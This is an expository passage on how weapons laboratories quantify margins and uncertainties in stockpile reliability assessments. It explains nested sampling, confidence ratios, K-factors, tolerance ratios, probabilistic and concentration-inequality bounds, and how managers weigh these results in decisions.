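Even if analysts have dealt with all of this, an estimate of a 90 percent chance that a device will work could mean very different things. The National Academies show this with two deliberately artificial scenarios.

In Scenario A, the engineers understand the materials very well, but loose manufacturing makes the devices differ from one another. Testing and analysis show that 90 percent of them work. In Scenario B, the devices are practically identical, so either all of them work or none do. The engineers are unsure about a material's properties, but 90 percent of the plausible values lead to success. They therefore have 90 percent confidence that every device works, and there is a 10 percent chance that every device fails.

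The difference becomes important if someone uses two devices to be safer. In Scenario A, both have to be bad for the attempt to fail. If the devices fail independently, the chance of at least one success is

1 − (0.1 × 0.1) = 0.99

In Scenario B the second device doesn't help, because it fails whenever the first one does. The chance of at least one success is still 90 percent, and would be even with a thousand devices.

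Testing, however, is more useful in Scenario B, where one successful test would prove that the whole stockpile works, than in Scenario A, where a successful test reveals almost nothing about the next device. A ban on testing is therefore a greater handicap when the doubt is of the kind in Scenario B.

Probability of frequency is a way of reporting results that distinguishes the two situations. It assigns a probability, which reflects ignorance, to each possible success or failure rate, which reflects variation. In Scenario A, there is a nearly 100 percent probability that the success rate is 0.9. In Scenario B, there is a 90 percent probability that the rate is 1 and a 10 percent probability that it is 0. Pilch and colleagues credit the approach to a 1981 paper by Stanley Kaplan and John Garrick, and Sandia's analysts had used it in earlier risk studies.

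Real cases usually lie somewhere between the two. If f is the unknown success rate, the chance that at least one of n devices works is

1 − E[(1 − f)ⁿ]

where E means the average over the possible values of f, weighted by their probabilities. Suppose there is a 90 percent probability that f is 0.95 and a 10 percent probability that it is only 0.45. The average success rate is again 90 percent, but two devices now give about a 97 percent chance of at least one success. Someone who knew only the 90 percent could not have worked this out.

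### Nested sampling

To get a result in this form from a simulation, analysts separate the inputs into epistemic ones, which have a single value that nobody knows exactly, and aleatory ones, which vary from unit to unit. Then they run one loop inside another:

1. Outer loop: choose a value for each unknown from its plausible range.
2. Inner loop: keep those values fixed, draw many sets of values for the quantities that vary, and run the simulation for each set.
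3. Plot the results of the inner loop as one cumulative curve, which shows the fraction of units that fall below each level of performance.
4. Go back to step 1, choose new values for the unknowns, and repeat.

The output is a family of curves, each showing how much the units would differ from one another if a particular guess about the unknowns were correct. The distance between the curves shows how much the unknowns affect the result.

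The detonator from earlier needs 100 volts, give or take 5, and its firing system supplies 150, give or take 10. Suppose nobody has fired one of these detonators in the cold. The engineers think cold raises the required voltage by the same amount for every detonator, somewhere between 0 and 45 volts. The outer loop picks an amount, and the inner loop pairs detonators with firing systems.

If the increase is 35 volts or less, no pair fails, because the weakest supply delivers 140 volts and no detonator needs more than that. If every voltage within each manufacturing range is equally likely, about 6 percent of pairs fail when the increase is 40 volts, and 25 percent fail when it is 45 volts. Most of the curves therefore show no failures, but a few show many.

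Suppose the engineers had skipped the outer loop and varied the effect of cold together with everything else, treating all values from 0 to 45 as equally likely. They would have calculated a single failure rate of about 2 percent. A manager would reasonably conclude that one pair in 50 is bad, and might install a backup. But the actual failure rate in the cold could be zero or as high as 25 percent, and the engineers could find out which by firing a few cold detonators.

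Miller gives an example of how analysts summarize such a family of curves. A component must perform above 9. From each curve, analysts read off the level that 99.5 percent of units exceed. These levels average 9.35, so the margin is 0.35. But the curves disagree, and analysts can claim a level of only 8.97 with 95 percent confidence, which is 0.38 below the average. This uncertainty is larger than the margin, so they can't yet claim with that confidence that the component passes, although their best estimate is that it does.

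### What the input ranges do to the answer

The result for the detonator depends heavily on the upper limit of 45 volts. If engineers had set the limit at 30 volts, they would have found no failures with the same code and detonators.

The National Academies raise this problem about the distributions that the laboratories showed them. The analysts had treated every value within an input's range as equally likely, so it was unclear what the shape of the output distribution meant. Its width depended directly on the ranges they chose and the few inputs they varied, and varying more inputs would almost certainly have increased it. A narrow output distribution could therefore mean that the weapon is robust, or only that the analysts varied few inputs or used narrow ranges.

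This is hard to avoid when the ranges come from judgment. The National Academies ask the laboratories to show how those judgments affect the result. Where analysts can't justify a probability distribution for an input, the Academies say they should only put bounds on the output and not assign probabilities within them. Raboin is similarly cautious about the extreme ends, or tails, of a distribution, where the failures are. Probabilistic simulations predict the tails poorly, and Raboin thinks people can waste effort trying to get them right.

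To search for cliffs, Pilch and colleagues recommend widening the ranges beyond what anyone can justify. This is good advice, since the engineers who stopped at 30 volts would have missed the cliff at 35. But analysts shouldn't report the fraction of failures in the widened range as a probability.

### Best estimate plus uncertainty

Analysts can report a single, deliberately pessimistic value for each quantity. Pilch and colleagues instead want best estimate plus uncertainty, which means the most likely value together with its quantified uncertainty. They want this for both tests and simulations so that people can combine the two, and they write that in their experience neither had traditionally been reported this way.

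They object to pessimistic values mainly because such values distort decisions. With stacked conservatism, for example, three analysts might each in turn take 10 percent off an estimate of 100, and the manager would see about 73 without knowing whether the system is weak or the analysts were careful. Pessimistic values also make it harder to find out which uncertainties matter, because an analyst who fixes one quantity at its worst value learns how the others behave only in that unlikely situation.

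Raboin, on the other hand, considers conservative estimates of the uncertainty prudent, because uncertainty is harder to characterize than margin. The two positions are compatible up to a point, since caution is much easier to detect and question when analysts report it separately as a generous uncertainty than when they build it into the best estimate. Pilch and colleagues also accept that a quantified uncertainty doesn't replace safety factors or backup systems.

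According to Raboin, the annual reliability figures for the military included a statistical confidence level until the mid-1960s. The figures combined test data with subjective judgments. A confidence level would have measured only the sampling error, and officials did not want to imply that it covered the judgments too. Their concern was reasonable, but omitting the confidence level left readers with no information about the uncertainty from either sampling or judgment. Best estimate plus uncertainty improves on this only if analysts include their doubts about judgments and models.

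### Grading the credibility of a simulation

Managers who receive a best estimate and an uncertainty from a simulation still need to know how far to trust them. Oberkampf, Pilch and Trucano (2007), in *Predictive Capability Maturity Model for Computational Modeling and Simulation*, proposed a grading system for this at Sandia. They reject the idea that a simulation is trustworthy because its physics is detailed or because a brilliant scientist ran it. Their model grades six elements of the work separately, from level 0, which relies mostly on personal judgment, to level 3, which requires formal evidence and independent review:

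| Element | Level 0 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Geometry | Little resemblance to the real system | Every component as built, including gaps and fasteners |
| Physics and materials | Unknown or purely empirical formulas | Physics-based models that need little tuning |
| Code verification | Minimal software testing | All important algorithms tested against known solutions |
| Solution verification | Numerical errors unknown or large | Numerical errors shown to be small for all important results |
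| Model validation | Few comparisons with measurements | Measured accuracy under conditions directly relevant to the use |
| Uncertainty and sensitivity | Not addressed | Both kinds of uncertainty treated fully, without significant assumptions |

The level needed also depends on what is at stake. Level 0 may be enough for a preliminary study, while level 3 is meant for decisions that rest on the simulation, such as certification. This is a problem for certifying the nuclear stages. Nobody can measure how an aged primary explodes, so a simulation of one probably can't reach level 3 for validation.

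Oberkampf and colleagues would prefer that nobody combine the scores. If managers insist on a summary, it should always include the minimum, average and maximum, so that a good average can't hide a zero. In their example, the scores are 1, 2, 1, 0, 1 and 0, so the summary would be 0, 0.8 and 2.

They also found that people commonly misread a rising score as a sign that the predictions had become more accurate. Suppose analysts with a 0 for uncertainty run several more simulations and discover that variation in the strength of some welds has a large effect. Their score rises to 1 and the manager learns of an existing weakness, but the prediction is no more accurate than before.

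The grades are judgments. *Development of a fourth generation predictive capability maturity model*, by Hills, Witkowski and colleagues, describes a later version as an "expert elicitation tool". Experts answer the same questions each time, but the tool doesn't measure anything independently of their judgment. According to Giunta, by 2010 Sandia required this kind of evidence for all work that its verification and validation program funded.

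### Faster computers and machine-learned models

Nested sampling takes a lot of computation. With 100 passes through the outer loop and 1,000 runs in each, analysts need 100,000 simulations, and in 2009 the laboratories could not sample their inputs at high fidelity.

Computing power has since grown greatly. NNSA's *Quarterly Highlights* (2025) report that Livermore used El Capitan, then the world's fastest supercomputer, to run sets of medium-resolution three-dimensional simulations for the annual assessment. Analysts also ran several at high resolution. The National Academies had stressed the importance of modeling turbulence in three dimensions, so this work addresses a real weakness. Sandia meanwhile improved Dakota, its uncertainty-analysis software, which can combine a few slow simulations with many faster, less accurate ones. NNSA reports that this made some analyses up to 100 times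 faster.

Input data have improved too. A library of nuclear data released in August 2024 includes better-tested uncertainties than earlier versions. *Advancing Nuclear Data Uncertainty Quantification* (Holmbeck, 2026) describes a Livermore tool that generates many plausible versions of such data, accounting for how the errors in different quantities are related. Analysts can run a simulation with each version and see how much the result changes.

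The more radical change is to replace most of the simulations with a surrogate, a machine-learned model that imitates the code and runs much faster. Khatiwada (2026), in *AI/ML Surrogate-Accelerated Learning and Inference in Nuclear Data Problems*, notes that without a surrogate, some analyses at Los Alamos would need thousands to millions of runs of the code.

The best public example comes from fusion research at the National Ignition Facility, a laser laboratory at Livermore that also supports stockpile stewardship. Kustowski, Gaffney and colleagues (2023), in *Machine Learning Enabled Quantitative Prediction of the First-Ever Igniting Inertial Confinement Fusion*, describe how they predicted the result of an experiment in December 2022. An experiment in August 2021 had come close to ignition, meaning that the fusion reactions release more energy than the laser delivers, but attempts to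 repeat it gave widely varying results. The researchers proceeded as follows:

1. They ran about 30,000 simulations with different values of eight inputs, and trained a neural network to imitate them.
2. For each past experiment, they worked backwards to find which hidden flaws, such as an uneven implosion, would explain the measurements. This took about a million evaluations, which only the neural network could do quickly enough.
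3. They combined the flaws from all the experiments into a statistical description of how much one attempt differs from the next.
4. They adapted the network to the new design, which used more laser energy, with only a few dozen new simulations, and applied the same variation to it.

They calculated that the new design had a 48 percent chance of ignition, compared with 7 percent for the old one. The experiment succeeded, and they report that later experiments with the new design were also consistent with the predictions.

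Other accounts of the same work give different numbers. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *High-performance computing, AI and cognitive simulation helped LLNL conquer fusion ignition* puts the chances at 50.2 percent for the new design and 17.3 percent for the old one. *Predicting fusion ignition at the National Ignition Facility with physics-informed deep learning* (Spears, Brandon and colleagues, 2025) gives more than 70 percent for the new design. We can't tell from one success which figure was best, since success would have been unsurprising under any of them. In all the accounts, the new design was much more promising than anything before it, and this was probably the more useful conclusion.

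The method is an impressive way to carry experience from one design to the next, because the researchers learned the variation from real experiments instead of choosing input ranges by judgment. But they could run nearly the same experiment several times and check the prediction afterwards, which analysts of a warhead's nuclear stages cannot do.

A surrogate also adds its own error. In *Uncertainty-aware Machine Learning Surrogates for Scientific Applications*, Safta, Sargsyan and Robbe (2025) point out that the training data are often limited, noisy or biased, and argue that a surrogate needs its own uncertainty estimate. Even a perfect surrogate would reproduce the errors of the code it imitates. Surrogates let analysts explore the code's inputs much more thoroughly, but analysts still need experiments to measure how far the code is from reality.

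## Computing the confidence ratio and reading it correctly

The confidence ratio is the margin divided by the uncertainty. Analysts can get several ratios from the same data, and no ratio implies a particular chance of failure until they define the uncertainty. Both problems arise even for the detonator, which needs 100 volts, give or take 5, and gets 150, give or take 10.

### Several ratios from the same data

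Goodwin and Juzaitis divide the margin by the sum of the uncertainties, which gives 50/15, or about 3.3. Raboin instead tells analysts at Livermore to add the squares of the uncertainties and take the square root:

U = √(10² + 5²) ≈ 11.2 volts, so M/U = 50/11.2 ≈ 4.5

Eardley and colleagues subtract the uncertainty from the margin before they divide. With an uncertainty of 15 volts:

M = 150 − 100 − 15 = 35 volts, so M/U = 35/15 ≈ 2.3

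Subtracting U from the margin first lowers the ratio by 1, so the pass mark becomes 0 instead of 1. Eardley and colleagues call their definition a convention and mention that others leave U out of the margin. The difference is harmless if everyone knows which definition is in use. But a manager who sees 2.3 for one component and 3.3 for another, computed under different definitions, might spend money improving the first when the two are equally good.

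Adding the uncertainties and taking the square root of the sum of their squares are correct under different conditions. Adding is right if 10 and 5 are hard limits and the engineers want to cover the worst case. The square root is right if 10 and 5 are standard deviations and the two voltages vary independently. Both voltages are then unlikely to be unfavorable at once, and the square root gives the standard deviation of the difference between them.

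The root-sum-square of two hard limits isn't itself a hard limit. If every voltage within each range is equally likely, about 4 percent of pairs give a margin more than 11.2 volts below the expected 50. The root-sum-square is also too small if both errors tend to reduce the margin at the same time. For example, cold might weaken the firing system's battery and also make the detonator harder to fire.

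The difference grows with the number of sources. Suppose 25 sources each contribute 3 volts of uncertainty to a 50-volt margin. Adding them gives 75 volts and a ratio of 0.67, which fails. Taking the square root of the sum of their squares gives 15 volts and a ratio of 3.3, which looks comfortable. Lucas, Owhadi and Ortiz, engineers at Caltech, object in *Rigorous Verification, Validation, Uncertainty Quantification and Certification through Concentration-of-Measure Inequalities* (2008) that analysts often use this second method without justifying it.

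Analysts can even get two ratios from one rule. In a textbook example that Raboin borrows, a beam carries a load at its midpoint. Engineers know the average and standard deviation of the load, the beam's length, its cross-section and the strength of its material. If they compare the bending force on the beam with the force it can resist, the ratio is about 2.5. If they compare the stress in the material with its strength, the ratio is about 3.5. The beam breaks in the same cases either way, so the two ratios can't both indicate the right chance of failure.

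This happens because the formulas multiply and divide uncertain quantities, while the ratio uses only the average and standard deviation of the result. Reliability engineers have a method that gives the same answer for both formulations, but it requires an explicit formula for failure. Raboin finds it hard to imagine applying the method to complex simulations.

### What chance of failure a ratio implies

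Suppose everyone agrees that the detonator's ratio is 3.3. The chance that a firing system fails to fire its detonator still depends on what the 15 volts of uncertainty represent:

| What U means | Ratio of 1 | Ratio of 2 | Ratio of 3.3 | Ratio of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard limit on the combined error | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| One standard deviation, normal distribution | 16% | 2.3% | 0.04% | Practically 0 |
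| One standard deviation, distribution unknown | Up to 50% | Up to 20% | Up to 8% | Up to 1% |
| Scale of a Cauchy distribution | 25% | 15% | 9% | 3% |

With a normal (bell-shaped) distribution, a ratio of 3.3 means that about 1 pair in 2,300 fails. If engineers know only the average and the standard deviation, they can use Cantelli's inequality, a standard result in probability. It gives the highest possible chance of failure for a ratio k:

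chance of failure ≤ 1/(1 + k²)

For a ratio of 3.3, this is about 8 percent, almost 200 times the figure for the normal distribution. In the worst case, roughly 8 percent of the pairs just fail and all the others have about 54.5 volts to spare, which still gives an average of 50 volts and a standard deviation of 15. A production line that makes good units with an occasional assembly error, a common cause of the failures in Sandia's tests, would produce a similar distribution.

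The Cauchy distribution has a central hump like the normal one, but its tails shrink so slowly that it has no standard deviation. Its scale is instead the distance from the center within which half of the values fall. To reduce the chance of failure to 1 in 1,000, engineers would need a ratio of about 320. A real firing system couldn't follow this distribution exactly, because the distribution allows impossible values such as minus a million volts. But engineers who have seen only typical units may not be able to tell which kind of tail the system has. Eardley and colleagues describe long tails in everyday terms as the chance that something is "broken". They note that in flight-critical aircraft systems, conservative engineering, long experience and backups have made this chance extremely small.

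They also write that if U is the standard deviation of a normal distribution, a ratio above 2 gives more than 99.8 percent assurance of success. The table gives only 97.7 percent for a ratio of 2 because they have already subtracted one U from the margin, so their ratio of 2 puts the best estimate three standard deviations above the threshold. They consider that assurance more than a weapon needs but probably too little for a car engine. At a failure rate of 0.13 percent, an engine that fires 6,000 times a minute would misfire about eight times a minute.

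Eardley and colleagues therefore consider it essential to estimate whether an uncertainty is closer to a 65, 90 or 99 percent confidence level, and think analysts can generally do so. The National Academies found no definition of U accepted across the laboratories, which did not even agree on whether it meant one standard deviation or two. For a particular gate, the laboratories said U was an attempt to cover the full range of possible error, and they wanted ratios well above 1 because that attempt might fall short. Wanting a higher ratio is sensible, but someone still has to decide how far above 1 is enough.

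Under Raboin's rule of thumb for uncertainties of one standard deviation, a ratio above 3 indicates high confidence, while a ratio below 2 calls for more detailed work because a better estimate might push it below 1. With normal distributions, ratios of 3 and 2 correspond to failure rates of about 0.1 and 2 percent. A ratio just above 1 would meet the laboratories' formal standard, but about one unit in six would fail. According to Diegert and colleagues, a ratio above 1 means a reliability of essentially "ONE" if U is a bound on missing knowledge, but a ratio of 1 means a reliability of 0.84 if U is the standard deviation of a normal distribution.

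A common way of drawing the ratio is also misleading. Analysts plot one bell curve for the threshold and another for performance, then shade the area where they overlap. In Raboin's example the averages are 3 and 8 and both standard deviations are 1, so the ratio is 5/√2, or 3.54. The shaded area is about 1.2 percent, but the chance that performance falls below the threshold is about 0.02 percent. Raboin writes that the shaded area equals the probability of failure, though the formula in Raboin's own appendix gives the smaller figure. A unit whose performance is low enough to fall in the shaded area still works unless its threshold is also unusually high. The National Academies similarly saw no obvious relation between how much one distribution overlaps another and confidence that a gate is passed.

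### Sandia's K-factor and tolerance ratio

Sandia often has measurements from many units, which lets its analysts define U precisely. Their simplest ratio is the K-factor, which Raboin traces to a 1963 monograph by D. B. Owen:

K = (average performance − requirement) / standard deviation

If performance follows a normal distribution, 84 percent of units meet the requirement when the K-factor is 1, about 98 percent when it is 2 and 99.9 percent when it is 3. Miller recommends the K-factor for screening many components quickly. Unlike the design laboratories' ratio, it does not account for uncertainty in the requirement.

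These percentages are best estimates. The average and standard deviation come from a sample, so the true share of good units could easily be lower. Raboin lists the K that engineers must measure to be 90 percent confident that a given share of units passes:

| Units tested | 95% pass | 99% pass | 99.9% pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3.40 | 4.67 | 6.11 |
| 15 | 2.33 | 3.21 | 4.22 |
| 20 | 2.21 | 3.05 | 4.01 |
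| 200 | 1.79 | 2.51 | 3.33 |
| No limit | 1.65 | 2.33 | 3.09 |

A measured K of 3.5 therefore supports a claim of 95 percent after 5 tests, 99 percent after 15 and 99.9 percent after 200.

Measuring performance takes far fewer tests than counting successes and failures. According to Raboin, engineers who record only pass or fail need about 2,300 consecutive passes to be 90 percent confident that 99.9 percent of units work. If they measure performance instead, they can make the same claim after 20 tests, provided K is above 4.01.

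Most of the saving comes from assuming a normal distribution. Twenty tests can't show how the worst unit in a thousand performs. Diegert and colleagues tell analysts to plot the data first and look for outliers, lopsided distributions and double humps, which may mean that two populations are mixed. These checks are useful, but Diegert and colleagues admit that tails heavier than normal are usually hard to detect in small or moderate samples, and those tails contain the failures that analysts are trying to rule out.

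Sometimes engineers can't measure performance and can only observe whether a unit worked. A detonator either fires at a given voltage or doesn't, so one test doesn't reveal its exact threshold. *Binary Data QMU*, by Robertson and Thomas, describes how Sandia handles such data. For reliability, analysts estimate an "all-fire level", the stimulus at which they are 95 percent confident that at least 99.9 percent of units will function. Each test provides less information than a measurement would, so they need more units, although they can test fewer if they choose each new stimulus based on earlier results. The estimate is again sensitive to the assumed distribution, and statistical tests are poor at showing whether that assumption is right.

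The tolerance ratio builds the confidence level into the calculation. It uses the margin and uncertainty defined earlier for a chosen share of units and a chosen level of confidence:

tolerance ratio = (estimate − requirement) / (estimate − confidence bound)

A ratio above 1 means that the confidence bound is above the requirement. The analysts can then claim, with the chosen confidence, that at least the chosen share of units passes. For the simulated component described earlier, which had to perform above 9, the ratio is:

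(9.35 − 9) / (9.35 − 8.97) = 0.35 / 0.38 ≈ 0.92

The component falls just short. The uncertainty here comes from missing knowledge, so the analysts could claim a pass if they reduced it from 0.38 to less than 0.35 and the estimate stayed the same.

Managers can't compare a tolerance ratio with a K-factor. Miller gives two samples of 15 units, with the limit again at 5.9. One sample has a K-factor of 4.1 and a tolerance ratio of 1.5. The other fails because its tolerance ratio is 0.8, even though its K-factor of 3.2 sounds good.

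Tolerance ratios are also a poor way to rank components. As engineers test more units, the confidence bound moves closer to the estimate, and the ratio keeps rising even if the component doesn't change. A tolerance ratio of 10 could reflect a wide margin or just thousands of tests. The K-factor doesn't have this problem, because testing more units doesn't shrink the real variation among them.

### How many units to test, and when age becomes a concern

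Miller's example of 13 and 110 tests shows how analysts can use the margin to plan ahead. Engineers tested all 150 units of a component during production. The average was 4.07, the limit was 7.1, and they estimated that 99 percent of units were below 5.6, which left a margin of 1.5. Suppose they want to test the component again years later. They would like an 80 percent chance of showing, with 95 percent confidence, that 99 percent of units are within the limit. The number of tests depends on the margin:

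| Margin | Tests needed |
|---|---|
| 4.875 or more | 4 |
| 3.0 | 6 |
| 1.5 | 13 |
| 0.75 | 34 |
| 0.375 | 110 |

Halving the margin from 3.0 to 1.5 roughly doubles the number of tests needed, but halving it from 0.75 to 0.375 more than triples it. Sampling error shrinks only with the square root of the number of tests, so when the margin is already narrow, halving it requires nearly four times as many tests. Even a very wide margin requires a few tests, because engineers need several units to estimate the spread.

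The plan depends on the old margin, so 13 tests may be too few if the component has deteriorated. This mistake is fairly safe. A small sample makes the confidence bound more pessimistic, so the engineers are more likely to reject a good component than to accept a bad one.

Analysts can also calculate when a deteriorating component will need attention. They fit a trend line to performance at different ages, estimate for each age the performance level that the required share of units exceeds, and draw a confidence bound below that level. The bound crosses the requirement at the age when the tolerance ratio falls to 1, which Miller calls the "alarm" age.

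The alarm, a confidence ratio of 1, comes well before most components are likely to fail. In an invented example, the requirement is 9, and the estimated level is 12 for new units and falls by 0.1 a year. The estimate reaches the requirement after 30 years. If the uncertainty starts at 0.5 and grows by 0.05 a year, the ratio falls to 1 after about 17 years. If better data halve the uncertainty throughout, the ratio reaches 1 at 22 years, although the component is aging as before.

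Miller illustrates the method with a straight trend line, but an alarm based on a straight line would come late if aging speeds up. Small trends are also easy to miss because the differences between units are typically large enough to hide a slow decline. Measuring the same units repeatedly removes these differences, and Diegert and colleagues recommend it where the test doesn't destroy the units.

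The National Academies consider the ratio most effective for tracking changes over time. They give the example of a weapon's gas bottle, which designers could replace when the ratio gets too low for the age of the gas. A questionable definition of U also matters less in tracking than in a single judgment, because it affects every year's ratio in a similar way. But the National Academies warn that the method may change faster than the warheads, and analysts have to allow for this. Raboin reports that the ratios of older weapons have mostly improved because analysts characterized the uncertainties better, so a rising ratio doesn't necessarily mean that the weapon has improved.

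### Wallstrom's probabilistic version

Wallstrom asked in 2011 why nuclear weapons should have their own statistical framework at all. In the original form of QMU, analysts don't specify any probability distributions. They have confidence in the weapon if the ratio exceeds 1 at every gate, and otherwise they don't. Wallstrom rebuilt this as a graphical model, a network that represents which uncertain quantities depend on which others:

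1. Give the quantity measured at each gate a probability distribution.
2. Count a gate as passed if the quantity falls within the acceptable range.
3. Count the system as successful if it passes every gate.
4. Calculate the probability of success, which is the system's reliability.

If every uncertainty has a hard limit, the two approaches agree exactly, because a ratio above 1 at every gate means a reliability of 1. But Wallstrom argues that most realistic distributions have no hard limit, or only one too wide to be useful. Analysts then have to choose a cutoff and use the distance to it as U, which can make U too small or too large.

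One of Wallstrom's examples is a system with four gates and normal distributions. The ratio can exceed 1 at every gate while the reliability is only 0.83. This figure matches a cutoff of two standard deviations, where the system has about a 95.4 percent chance of passing each gate:

0.954⁴ ≈ 0.83

In the other example, the error in a single quantity is the sum of four independent normal errors. The ratio can be below 1 even though the reliability is 0.9999, because the analysts add up the independent uncertainties too cautiously. If each error has a standard deviation of 1 and they cut it off at two standard deviations, the four cutoffs add up to 8. But the standard deviation of the sum is only 2, so they don't declare confidence until the margin is four of those standard deviations wide.

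Wallstrom's version of QMU requires distributions that may be unknown, but Wallstrom argues that analysts who cut off the tails are also choosing a distribution. They are giving extreme errors a probability of zero. This is the worst possible choice, since thinner tails make the risk look smaller and tails "can't get any thinner than zero". Wallstrom recommends trying many distributions instead.

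This is a convincing criticism of treating a ratio above 1 as a guarantee. Wallstrom states the conclusion mildly in the journal version, writing that QMU confidence is "not always a good proxy for reliability". It is less clear that the replacement would help with a warhead's nuclear stages, because the answer depends on the distribution tails the analysts assume. Trying many of them could produce a range as wide as the detonator's, which ran from 0 to 9 percent. The National Academies' preference for plain bounds where analysts can't justify a distribution applies here too. Wallstrom's version should be most useful where engineers have reasonable data on each gate and want to know how the risks accumulate across all of them.

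### Guaranteed bounds on the chance of failure

Lucas and colleagues avoid choosing a distribution. They use a concentration inequality, a theorem about how far a result that depends on many independent inputs is likely to stray from its average. The one they apply, McDiarmid's inequality, gives:

chance of failure ≤ exp(−2(M/U)²)

M is the average performance minus the threshold, or zero if the average is below the threshold. U has a precise definition:

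1. Pick one input and find the largest change in performance it can cause by moving between any two values in its range, with the other inputs set wherever they make that change largest.
2. Do the same for every other input.
3. Square these changes, add them and take the square root.

In its simplest form, the bound requires independent inputs with known ranges, an exact model, and an exact figure for the average. Analysts don't need to know how likely the values within each range are.

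To find the ratio that guarantees a failure rate of at most 1 percent, set the right-hand side to 0.01 and solve:

M/U = √(ln(100)/2) ≈ 1.52

To bound the failure rate at one in a million, the ratio must be 2.63. These figures are less lenient than they look next to Raboin's 3, because this U counts the full width of each range and is therefore larger. The firing system's voltage can vary by 20 volts across its full range and the detonator's threshold by 10, so U is √(20² + 10²), or about 22.4 volts, and the ratio is 2.2. The failure rate is then at most about 1 in 22,000, although no pair of firing system and detonator would fail if the ranges are right.

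The bound is more useful when there are many inputs, because independent errors rarely all go the wrong way together. In the earlier example, 25 sources could each shift the voltage by up to 3 volts either way, and adding those shifts gave a ratio of 0.67 and no confidence. The bound uses each source's full range of 6 volts, so U is √(25 × 6²), or 30 volts, and the ratio is 1.67. If the sources are independent, this guarantees a failure rate below 0.4 percent.

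The bound is much less useful near a cliff. Suppose a petrol engine's output is 100 when the fuel ignites and 0 when it doesn't, and the minimum acceptable output is 50. If the range of the spark includes values too weak to ignite the fuel, U is at least 100 and the margin is at most 50. The ratio can't exceed 0.5, so the bound on the failure rate can't fall below 61 percent, even if the spark is too weak only once in a billion times. Engineers would do better to measure the margin in spark energy, as they would in an ordinary QMU analysis.

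Lucas and colleagues also show how to combine several requirements, which the design laboratories don't attempt for a whole weapon. Analysts add up the bounds on the probability of failing each requirement. With ten requirements, each needs a ratio of 1.86, instead of the 1.52 needed for a single requirement, to keep the total below 1 percent. The lowest ratio largely determines the combined ratio. A system with ratios of 1 and 2 has a combined ratio of 0.999, so raising the 2 would barely change the result.

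They present this partly as a way to avoid tests, and estimate that it would take 23,025 tests to show by testing alone that a system fails at most 1 percent of the time. This overstates the difficulty. If no unit fails, 459 tests are enough for 99 percent confidence, because a system with a 1 percent failure rate would have less than a 1 percent chance of passing them all (0.99⁴⁵⁹ ≈ 0.0099). Even 459 tests are far too many for an expensive system, so a model that could replace most of them would still be valuable.

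But the model has to be good, and engineers have to measure how good it is. When the model is imperfect, Lucas and colleagues add a second term to U for how much the gap between model and reality can change as the inputs vary. They also reduce the margin to allow for the model's average error and for estimating the averages from a limited number of runs. The ratio for a 1 percent bound then rises to 1.63. To find the new term, engineers must run the real system and the model with the same inputs, look for the inputs that change the disagreement most, and repeat experiments to detect causes that the model leaves out. Nobody can do this for the nuclear stages of a warhead. Lucas and colleagues demonstrated their approach on computer-simulated rings that implode and explode.

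*Optimal Uncertainty Quantification* (Owhadi, Sullivan and colleagues, 2010) takes the idea further. Analysts list every assumption they are prepared to make about a system, then search for the highest and lowest chances of failure consistent with those assumptions. These are the tightest bounds the assumptions allow. Cantelli's inequality is a simple example, since it gives the exact worst case for someone who knows only an average and a standard deviation. For the detonator, the worst-case chance of failure is zero if the analyst trusts the hard limits, but 8 percent if the analyst knows only that the pairs average 50 volts to spare, with a standard deviation of 15.

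## Using margins and uncertainties in a decision

Suppose a manager is deciding whether to replace a batch of old detonators. The worst-case chance of failure could be zero or 8 percent, depending on which of the analysts' assumptions the manager believes, and the money for new detonators could be spent on something else. QMU doesn't settle the decision, but Pilch and colleagues describe QMU as a way to support decisions, and much of their paper is about how managers should combine its results with everything else they know.

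### Why the ratios are not enough

The simplest policy is to decide from the list of confidence ratios and nothing else:

Decision = f(M₁/U₁, M₂/U₂, …, Mₙ/Uₙ)

A manager might repair everything with a ratio of margin to uncertainty below 2 and leave the rest alone. Pilch and colleagues call this risk-based decision making. They prefer risk-informed decision analysis, in which quantified risk is one input alongside judgment, cost and other factors.

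Pilch and colleagues object to the simple policy mainly because it creates what they call "the illusion of the absence of judgment". The analysts already used judgment when they chose the failure modes, thresholds and input ranges, and a manager who sees only the ratios can't tell where they did so. Sharp and Wood-Schultz had wanted managers to consider "other factors" alongside the ratios. Pilch and colleagues think even this gives the ratios too much weight, because some of those factors may already be hidden in them.

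Another reason is that ratios can differ in credibility. Kaplan and Garrick defined risk by asking what can happen, how likely it is and what the consequences would be. Pilch and colleagues add a fourth question, how much confidence to have in those answers. A manager who looked only at the ratios would treat two components with a ratio of 2.5 alike, even if one figure came from firing 200 units and the other from a simulation that nobody had compared with an experiment.

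Some doubt about the simulation always stays outside the ratio, because nobody has a reliable way to estimate a code's error on a new problem. If analysts could include all of that doubt in U, they would not need to assess the simulation's credibility separately. Sandia's maturity model, which grades simulations, gives managers some information about the doubt that U leaves out.

Sandia's older practice layered conservatism across the requirements, the scenarios and the assessments. Engineers then asserted, mostly from test results, that the margin was adequate, and peer reviewers challenged the assertion. According to Pilch and colleagues, this process did little to explain why the hardware behaved as it did or which uncertainties mattered most.

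The older practice did have a fixed rule, which is hard to bend. A manager who may weigh "other factors" can also use them to excuse a bad ratio. Pilch and colleagues guard against this by requiring a record complete enough for others to trace and reproduce the decision. Such a record should expose a weak excuse, provided someone outside the program can read it.

They also answer critics with the opposite worry, that managers will treat the numbers as decisive whatever the policy says. They say this has not happened in nuclear power or environmental regulation, where US agencies have written guidance against it. But they acknowledge that Garrick, writing with Robert Christie in 2002, wanted nuclear power policy to become more risk-based, so not all experienced analysts saw such a change as a fault.

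Another worry is that scientists will keep postponing decisions because they would rather reduce an uncertainty than report it. Pilch and colleagues answer that officials will decide with or without good information. This is a good argument for giving managers an honest estimate of U now instead of a smaller one in five years.

### Four responses to a low ratio

Managers can respond to a low ratio by changing the design, replacing a part, paying for an experiment or leaving the weapon alone. The detonator example shows how the choices differ. Suppose aging has raised the voltage the detonators need from 100 to about 120, and engineers are unsure of the new figure by 10 volts either way. The firing system still supplies 150 volts, give or take 10, and the detonators still differ from one another by up to 5. The margin is then 30 volts and the uncertainty is 25:

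| Decision | Margin | Uncertainty | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave everything alone | 30 | 25 | 1.2 |
| Fit new detonators | 50 | 15 | 3.3 |
| Redesign the firing system to supply 170 volts | 50 | 25 | 2.0 |
| Fire some old detonators to learn what they need | 20 to 40 | 15 | 1.3 to 2.7 |

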